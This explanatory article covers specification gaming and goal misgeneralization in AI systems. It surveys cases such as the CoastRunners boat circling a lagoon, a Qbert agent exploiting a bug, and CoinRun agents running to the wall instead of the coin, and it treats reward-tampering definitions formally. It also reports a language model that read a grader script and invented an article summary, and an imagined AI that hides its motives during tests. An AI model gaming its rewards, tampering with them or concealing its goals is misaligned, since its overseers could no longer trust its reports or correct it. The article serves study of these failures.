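# Unforeseen strategies for a known reward and unforeseen learned objectives in AI systems

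## Rewards, intended goals and learned objectives

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are two ways in which a machine learning system can go against its designers' wishes without breaking down. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the reward as its designers wrote it without achieving what they wanted. In goal misgeneralization, a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations even though its feedback in training was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes much the same pair, which it calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, as routes by which an AI model can become misaligned, meaning that it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Specification gaming can surprise the people who build and test a system with an unforeseen strategy for a known reward, while goal misgeneralization can surprise them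 with an unforeseen learned objective.

### How training selects a policy

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually adjusting those parameters to improve an objective function, which measures how well the model is doing. In reinforcement learning, the objective is a reward, a number the system receives for its actions. Training adjusts the policy, the function that takes in what the system has observed so far and outputs its next action. The reward may be simple, such as the points in a video game, or it may have several parts. For example, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward in each round is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network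 that stands in for a human judge.

Designers see how the policy behaves in training situations, where the reward still corrects it. After training, the policy meets test situations, in an experiment or in the world, that may differ from anything in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show why this matters in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and s for the scoring function, which grades a policy on the training data. Training searches for a θ with a high s. Suppose two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, give policies that both score well on the training data but act differently on the test data. The score doesn't determine which one training produces. That depends on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of a given architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others, and on chance factors such as the random initial values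 of the parameters.

A policy's goal therefore affects whether training keeps the policy only through the behaviour it produces in training and the reward that behaviour earns. In the coding agent's case, a policy that aims only to pass the correct tests earns less than one that also passes the faulty tests and satisfies the reward model. Wherever the reward is flawed in this way, training pushes away from the motive the designers intended. High reward narrows the range of possible policies but does not determine which one training produces. The essay adds that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without picking up some kinds of cheating that the reward would favour, because they never happened to try them, and that their behaviour stays closer to what they learned earlier from imitating text.

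Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world. It earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. The order changes between episodes, but in training a partner bot that knows the order often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow it. After training, the researchers replaced this bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following as the penalties mounted, even though it could observe its past reward, and scored far lower than a policy that moves at random. In training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" had required much the same moves. Following the partner was a *proxy*, something that correlated with the reward in training but might not later.

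When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is also a failure to generalize, but it is a failure of capability, because the stuck agent doesn't competently pursue any goal. The paper provisionally defines a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would get it to do the task well there. It counts the model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

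A system's *learned objective* is the goal that best describes what it competently pursues. The system need not represent that goal internally or desire it. This definition is inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of attributing goals to a thing because doing so helps to predict its behavior.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives, following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is their attempt to formalise those wishes, which they use to build the system. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is whatever best describes what the system then does.

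Rudner and Toner apply the same division to a robot that has to move a mug. The wish is that the robot moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking anything. The blueprint might be an expression that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. The behaviour is what the robot does once someone switches it on. Even in this simple case, the blueprint omits part of the wish, because it doesn't penalize the robot for cracking the mug while setting it down promptly in the right spot.

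The *intended goal* is what the designers want, the *stated reward* is what they specify, and the system's behaviour reveals the *learned objective*. Unforeseen strategies are failures in which the stated reward differs from the intended goal, while unforeseen learned objectives are failures in which the system learns something other than the stated reward.

A gap between the intended goal and the stated reward can lead to specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is hard, the arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward. Such gaps are hard to avoid, partly because people tend to include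 their own ideas about how to reach the goal when they write a reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which a reward function mostly reflects what people want for its own sake but also gives a little weight to what they want as a means. A system that optimizes this function performs poorly when measured by the true reward.

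Goal misgeneralization arises from a gap between the stated reward and the behaviour. The sphere agent was correctly rewarded only for the right order, but more than one goal was consistent with that reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, where several goals fit the specification on the training data but diverge on new data.

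"Blueprint" can mean either the rule the designers wrote down or the signal that training actually used, the *implemented reward*. The two can differ because of a bug or because a learned stand-in replaced the rule, and the difference affects what training selects. Krakovna and colleagues report a simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object and was rewarded according to human judgements of what a camera showed. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a question-answering experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. In both cases the designers would have said that they were rewarding success, but the implemented reward depended on whether the system appeared to succeed.

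The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Designers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the system may then generalize badly from what they specified. Sometimes nobody can tell which failure has occurred. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice in response to a question about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that few such questions came up in the tuning. If so, "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did, and the advice is goal misgeneralization. But the people who judged the answers were instructed to put helpfulness first during training. If they would have preferred the advice, the feedback itself was at fault. The output is the same in both cases, so distinguishing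 them requires information about the training.

### Surprise about means and surprise about ends

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in the racing game CoastRunners that earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track. Instead of finishing the course, it went in circles hitting the same blocks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent in CoinRun that earned reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training.

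The people who trained the boat chose its reward, so they knew what it would be rewarded for, but they did not foresee that it could earn that reward by circling. The circling is an *unforeseen strategy*, an unexpected way of scoring well on the implemented reward. In the coin example, even a close reading of the reward rule would not reveal what the agent was after. The surprise there, if there is any, is about the agent's goal rather than its method.

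That qualification is needed because goal misgeneralization is not always a surprise. Researchers often design an experiment to produce a particular wrong goal. The term *unforeseen learned objective* is narrower. It means a learned objective that differs from the stated reward and that nobody had listed beforehand. Whether anyone had listed it has to be checked in the historical record, because it isn't part of the definition of goal misgeneralization.

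### Goal hypotheses

A *goal hypothesis* is a possible description of what a trained system is pursuing, such as "visit the spheres in the right order" or "follow the partner". Goal hypotheses are used to predict what the system will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) observe in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that if an agent behaves as if it has a certain goal, people can make reasonable predictions about what it will do in untested situations. They also derive bounds on how far behaviour alone can support such predictions, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

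Similar hypotheses about an AI's motivations can lead to different predictions. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares an AI that seeks reward with one that seeks to keep its influence over how the deployed system behaves. The two may act alike in ordinary training. But if developers test them by credibly offering high reward for a harmful act, the reward-seeker accepts, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while the influence-seeker declines so that its motives stay hidden. An investigator who had considered only reward-seeking might well mistake this refusal for good behaviour.

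The list of candidate goals therefore has to come first, as research on goal recognition makes explicit. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky's *GRAIL* (2026) takes a set of candidate goals as input, learns one policy for each from demonstrations, and scores observed behaviour against every policy. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a language model a set of hypotheses about the goal of someone rearranging blocks, and the model judges which ones fit the moves so far. Often the moves do not determine the goal. In one problem, the model rated all the hypotheses equally likely after a single block was put down; in another, it cut 21 hypotheses to 8 and had no good grounds for going further. More observations would help in such cases, but not if the true goal were missing from the set, because a procedure that ranks only the candidates it receives would then rank a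 wrong one highest. Philosophers of science use the term *unconceived alternative* for a hypothesis that would fit the evidence but that nobody has thought of.

A trained system may have no true goal to identify. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an experiment with up to 1,000 linear networks, each of which learned one of two artificial tasks. Classifiers trained on the networks' raw weights could not learn to tell which task a network had been given. The paper concludes that networks do not encode goals directly and that, for most problems, most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. Two toy tasks are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The result also concerns weights, whereas the sphere agent's behaviour distinguished between its candidate goals as soon as the bot changed. The doubt is therefore a stronger objection to searching a network for its one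 real goal than to asking which description of its behaviour will hold in a new situation.

People who forecast the goals of future AI systems have to write such lists with no behaviour to go on. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, sorts the possibilities for an imagined system into six:

- the goals in its written specification
- the goals its developers intended
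- some distorted version of either
- reward itself
- proxies for reward, including things such as power and resources that are useful for almost any purpose
- other goals

The last entry is a catch-all that explicitly covers anything not on the list. The scenario needed a specific choice, so its AIs come to value those generally useful things for their own sake. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk, that the team had given this guess a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and said that any single specific guess is unlikely to be right. The list of candidates also keeps growing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for taking reward-seeking seriously, chiefly that it is a simple goal and needs no roundabout reasoning, also support a number of similar goals.

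A catch-all entry allows for the possibility that a list is incomplete, but it is not evidence that such lists have missed anything. Finding that evidence requires comparing what trained systems have done with what people expected. How do the recorded cases, especially those in the public list of specification gaming examples that Victoria Krakovna has maintained since 2018, divide between unforeseen strategies and unforeseen learned objectives? And which kind shows that people's lists of goal hypotheses are incomplete?

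## Unforeseen strategies for a known reward

The boat in the game CoastRunners is the most familiar example of an unforeseen strategy. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it, and what its trainers had expected, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players think the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route, and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark that tested reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

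The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after a boat knocked them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. Clark (2025) writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the boat set itself on fire so that it could run over a single high-score barrel again, whereas in the 2016 account the fires are a side effect. Clark also recalls that Amodei loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem".

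Anyone could have gone to look at where the targets were, but nobody had worked out which behaviour their layout favoured.

### From a reward to the behaviour that maximizes it

A reward function gives a number for any behaviour someone puts to it. It does not come with a list of behaviours ranked by score, so finding the top one takes a search, and designers usually search only among the behaviours they already have in mind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, describes how this goes wrong. Let U be the criterion that a programmer gives to an AI, and V the programmer's own standard of what is good. The programmer thinks through a set of policies, Π_N, and finds that one of them, π₁, has the highest expected U. It also does well on V, so building an AI that maximizes U looks like a good idea. But the AI searches another set, Π_M, which contains π₁ and also a policy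 π₀ that the programmer never considered. In symbols, with E[U | π] for the expected value of U under policy π:

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁], while E[V | π₀] is far below E[V | π₁].

For the boat, U is the game score, V is finishing the race quickly, π₁ is racing well and π₀ is circling the lagoon. "Maximum" is slightly too strong, since nobody showed that circling the lagoon earns the highest possible score. A strategy can cause trouble as long as it outscores the ones the designers thought of and training can find it.

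Yudkowsky's main example involves no trained system. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing the data from its senses, and suggested that this would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied during the question period that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Encrypted data looks random and hardly compresses, but once the AI has the key, it can compress the data to almost nothing, which is an enormous gain. Everyone in the room knew the proposed reward, but Yudkowsky had searched further than Schmidhuber for ways to maximize it, so a strategy that one person has not foreseen may be obvious to another.

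Researchers can work with a reward for years without finding every strategy that scores well on it. They have widely used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to compare learning algorithms. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) reports that in 2021 a better-optimized agent cartwheeled and outdid earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative*, a companion entry to Yudkowsky's, offers several conjectures about why people stop searching early. People may conclude that an agent maximizing U will do π₁ because π₁ increases U, without showing that nothing else increases U more. They may also fail to think of options that are odd or that they would dislike. One objection to the point about disliked options is that chess players routinely look for their opponents' best moves. According to the entry, this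 takes a deliberate effort to adopt the opponent's point of view, which people may not make for a machine they feel warmly about. These conjectures are armchair psychology based on a handful of anecdotes, but the first fits the OpenAI account. Racing along the route does raise the score, and the team seems not to have asked whether anything raised it more.

An invented example shows how little arithmetic the question can require. Suppose that following a course pays 10 points every 5 steps, and that circling in a loop pays 30 points every 10 steps. Suppose also that a point earned t steps from now counts for only γᵗ points today, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use some such discount. Ignoring the end of the course, following it is worth

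10γ⁵ + 10γ¹⁰ + 10γ¹⁵ + … = 10γ⁵ / (1 − γ⁵),

and the loop is worth

30γ¹⁰ + 30γ²⁰ + 30γ³⁰ + … = 30γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰).

Because 1 − γ¹⁰ equals (1 − γ⁵)(1 + γ⁵), the loop is worth more exactly when 3γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵. That simplifies to γ⁵ > 1/2, so the loop wins when γ is above about 0.87. At γ = 0.8 the course is worth 4.9 points and the loop 3.6. At γ = 0.99 the course is worth 194 and the loop 284. (Ignoring the end of the course flatters the course, which in a real race stops paying at the finish line.)

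The reward was known in this example, and only the calculation was missing. The answer also depends on γ, which is not part of the rule for awarding points. Two designers could agree on every detail of the scoring and the layout and still expect different behaviour because one of them assumed a more patient agent.

The obvious fix is a bonus for finishing, but its size has to be calculated. If the course takes 200 steps and γ is 0.99, the bonus must exceed 860 points for finishing to yield a higher return than looping forever. All the targets along the course are worth only 400 points in total.

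Designers can reward progress without creating such loops. They often add small rewards along the way to a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 result that identifies a safe form of it. The designer chooses any function φ that assigns a number to each state, such as how far along the course the boat is, and adds a reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. When these rewards are discounted and summed over time, everything cancels except −φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The boat loses whatever it gained by moving forward when it comes round again, so the added rewards can't change which policy is best.

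Krakovna and colleagues attribute the CoastRunners behaviour to a shaping reward that lacked this form. They are right about the mathematics, but the reward may not have been a shaping reward, because shaping supplements a reward for the final outcome and OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing.

### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse and colleagues turned the general worry into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

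J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, then moving from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. In CoastRunners, π could be racing the course as a human player ordinarily would, and π′ could be circling in the lagoon.

Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Rewarding the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms earns the robot more than another while being worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, 1 to 0, but lower on the true reward, 1 to 2. Rounding the values can also make the pair hackable. Suppose the rooms are worth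 1, 1.5 and 3, and the owner sets the reward for each at 1. The attic and bedroom together then earn 2 and the kitchen earns 1, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined. If the kitchen were worth 2, a reward of 1 for each room would be safe. Even with three rooms, it is hard to tell by eye which simplifications are harmless.

With a richer set of policies, almost no pairs of reward functions are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. The argument is simplest for policies that can remember the past. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same expected return. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. The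 agent can toss a weighted coin at the start and follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the expected return rises steadily on both rewards, so any other policy π matches this mixture at some value λ = α on the first reward and some value λ = β on the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

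This does not prove that every imperfect reward will go wrong. Hackable means only that some change of policy would raise one reward while lowering the other, and the paper calls the definition "arguably too strict". Because the definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, it also counts policies that do very well on the true reward but badly on the proxy. The paper notes that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet that possibility is enough to make the pair hackable. With a finite set of policies, there is also always a different, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the true one.

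*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way closer to what people usually mean by the term. The definition uses a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the boat is reward hacking if the base policy is human play, because human players finish the race. It might not be if the base policy steers at random and makes no progress.

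Neither definition specifies when the problem will appear. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising. A designer who checked the behaviour before the collapse would have found nothing wrong. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a case from Atari games in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's reward from the model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

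### Faulty rules and faulty implementations

In CoastRunners, the game applied its scoring rule correctly, but the rule was a poor stand-in for racing. Other unforeseen strategies depend on a mistake in implementing the rule. The standard example comes from Qbert, an Atari game in which the player hops between platforms. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested whether a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s could compete with newer methods. The algorithm adds random noise to a network's parameters to produce hundreds of variants, has each variant play the game, and averages the best scorers to make the next network.

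One of the resulting agents completed the first level and then began to jump from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the second round. The platforms started to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why this happened. The trick was also unreliable, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 trials with slightly different starting conditions. It still averaged about 263,000 points over all 30, compared with 12,775 for the best agent that a rival algorithm produced in the same training time.

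The same experiment in the same game also produced a strategy that, like the one in CoastRunners, didn't rely on a bug. An agent gathered some points, stopped trying to complete the level, and waited for an enemy to come close. Then it jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win the life back, and the agent kept repeating the cycle.

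Researchers call the exploitation of a badly defined reward *reward gaming* and usually contrast it with *reward tampering*, a term they use in broader and narrower senses. In the broad sense, tampering is any exploit that works because the reward's implementation is faulty or within the agent's reach, so the blinking platforms count as tampering and the enemy-baiting loop as gaming. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use the term only when the agent influences the reward process itself, for instance by altering the code that computes the reward or the information that reaches that code. In one of their partly real examples, a capable agent could in principle write its own score by using a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. It is unclear whether the Qbert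 agent tampered in this narrower sense, because it triggered a bug and collected the points, but nobody established whether it had interfered with the scoring or only with the progress of the game. Krakovna and colleagues likewise keep "tampering" for agents that manipulate the representation of their objective. They treat simulator bugs as wrong assumptions in the design of the task, like a traffic planner's assumption that the routing software has no security holes.

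A toy environment shows how unstable the boundary between reward gaming and reward tampering is. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes an agent that waters tomatoes and earns reward for the number that look watered. If the agent steps onto a bucket tile, which represents putting the bucket over its head, every tomato looks watered. The paper classifies this as reward gaming. Under the definition that Everitt and colleagues use, it clearly counts as tampering with the reward function's input, though Tom Everitt and Victoria Krakovna co-wrote both papers. Skalse and colleagues call the distinction "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering too, if the description of the world's state included its effects.

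Even if it is imprecise, the distinction helps in deciding what to repair. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* recommends a more accurate reward to counter gaming, and more secure software, hardware and feedback to counter tampering. The two problems also differ in what a designer could have foreseen. The boat's lagoon strategy followed from the scoring rule and the map, but predicting Qbert's blinking platforms would have required going through the game's code, since they didn't follow from any rule a player could have read in a manual. The boat's stated and implemented rewards were the same and both differed from the intended goal, whereas Qbert's implemented reward differed from the scoring rule that the game's makers presumably intended.

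### How to recognise the kind

The boat and both Qbert agents score well on the reward used in training, so reading that reward explains their behaviour after the fact. The points available in the lagoon explain why training favoured circling over racing. When an agent exploits a bug, the reward as implemented explains its behaviour. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the blinking platforms, but the score counter explained why their algorithm kept an agent that set them off.

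Reward is a weaker explanation of an agent's strategy when another strategy would earn just as much. Leike and colleagues built a miniature boat race modelled on CoastRunners, in which an agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile earns as much as sailing round the track. The reward therefore explains why training wouldn't eliminate this behaviour, but not why an agent does it rather than race. In CoastRunners itself, the loop earned more reward than racing.

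A strategy can meet this test without being bad. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surprised human experts in its match against the champion Lee Sedol with a pivotal move now known as Move 37. The move was unforeseen, but it served the objective of winning, which was what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues put it on a spectrum with the flipped Lego block and concede that they have no objective way to tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones. Both kinds earn a high reward, so a designer has to consult the intended goal to tell them apart.

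Some specification gaming is foreseen. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, each with a deliberate loophole. In one, a language model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and the model knows that a loose automatic check will look only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring script, saw what it checked, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. All the frontier models tested exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning did so 32 to 170 percent more often than its predecessor. Because the researchers had listed the exploits in advance, these results show how readily models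 use known loopholes, not unforeseen ones.

Knowing why a behaviour earned reward does not establish what the agent was pursuing. The boat's circling raised its score whether the agent had learned to pursue points, targets or just that particular turn.

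## Unforeseen learned objectives

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the video game CoinRun. The coin earned 10 points, nothing else earned any, and the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. They then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ran to the wall instead of the coin, even though reaching the wall earned nothing.

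When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it in the test levels, and higher percentages helped further. The researchers also made the coin invisible to estimate how often an agent that ignored it would miss it. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this estimate, so the coin seems to have had some influence on where it went.

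### Two definitions

A broken agent would also have missed the coin. To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states a system passes through and actions it takes. One explanation treats the system as an *agent* that is trying to maximize some reward function R. The other treats it as a *device*, a fixed rule d that turns each observation into an action without aiming at anything. Since nobody knows which R or which d to assume, each explanation averages over many:

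p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) and η_dev(d) are prior probabilities, the weights that the reward functions and devices carry before anyone has seen the behaviour. The terms p_agt(τ | R) and p_dev(τ | d) are the probabilities of the trajectory if the system is pursuing R or following d. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over what the policy is pursuing:

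η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Observing a trajectory raises the weight of the reward functions that make it probable and lowers the weight of the others. A reward function missing from the sum keeps a weight of zero whatever the system does.

The researchers tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid in which the possible goals were squares, using scripted trajectories instead of training a system to produce them. For paths that led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, which favours the agent explanation by a factor of about eight million. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The formula can therefore tell agents from devices in clear cases. In a complex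 environment, the sums quickly become intractable and a sensible prior is hard to write down, so for the video games the researchers watched their agents and proposed a learned objective for each by hand.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without using a reward function, and their definition applies to any learning system. In brief, the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the test setting but behave consistently with a different goal. Langosco and colleagues don't require this capability. Under their definition, an agent that purposefully heads for the wrong place has misgeneralized its goal even if it could not have reached the right one. Shah and colleagues would call that a failure of capability.

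It is sometimes hard to tell whether a system meets the capability condition. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained their own CoinRun agents and found signs that the agents' internal state did not represent the coin at all. Shah and colleagues provisionally define an agent as capable of a task if a little more training would teach it to do the task. A little more training would probably teach an agent that already runs and jumps well to collect coins, so by this definition it probably counts as capable of collecting them even if it doesn't represent them.

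### Why several goals fit the same training data

Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented assistant that learns to book flights by watching a user, Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, and it looks for weights under which the flight Alice chose always scores highest. Alice's own weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three. The assistant happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. The two sets of weights give the scores below.

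| Flights on offer | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First booking: cost 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| First booking: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First booking: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second booking: cost 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| Second booking: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second booking: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

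Both sets of weights reproduce Alice's two choices, because each time she took the only non-stop flight available. The bookings contain no mistake, and the assistant has learned correctly that Alice hates stops. But when it can choose between several non-stop flights, it will prefer expensive ones and ones at night.

An agent can learn an unintended objective even when people label all its training data correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. The agent may learn to do that, or it may learn to predict what the human engineer would say about the code. Both policies are optimal in training, but their predictions differ when the engineer makes a mistake.

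A system can learn the wrong goal even when some of its training data distinguishes that goal from the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do substantially worse on the true goal there. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, or 0.01 if 1 percent of levels are distinguishing. If training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one.

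This theorem shows only that a wrong goal is possible. The goal that training produces depends on its inductive biases, which Langosco and colleagues expect to favour proxies that are simpler for the network to detect or that occur more often than the reward.

### Mazes, keys and a permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues ran three further experiments in games from the same collection. In the first, a mouse in a maze earned reward for reaching cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then retrained it with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. To their surprise, the mouse kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

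The second maze had no special location. In training, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). This is a weaker example than the coin because the training reward was for yellow lines, which doesn't determine which of the two new objects is the better substitute. The researchers therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines.

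In the third game, the agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest, and only opening chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them all was nearly the same as opening as many chests as possible. Keys are also a denser target than chests, which may be why the agent learned to value them.

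Even in CoinRun, watching the agent run to the end of the level is not enough to tell exactly what its objective was. It might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall next to where the coin used to be. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The network has two outputs, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell once the agent was past it. Across 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The network had thus learned two proxies, the wall in the critic's estimate and rightward movement in the agent's behaviour. An investigator who inferred the goal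 from the critic's estimate would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Partners, shields and a needless question

The agent that followed its partner around the coloured spheres came from a DeepMind project on learning from others. In training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order and carry on alone. It was never rewarded for following itself, although a side task trained it to predict where the partner was. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with the misleading bot, which they call an "anti-expert", they kept the bot present throughout. The agent followed it and received repeated penalties, although it would have incurred none by standing still. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) add in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that nobody had designed the agent to fail in this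 way.

They did construct other cases, such as a grid with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if it hits a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes collected shields about as often as a randomly moving agent once the monsters were gone.

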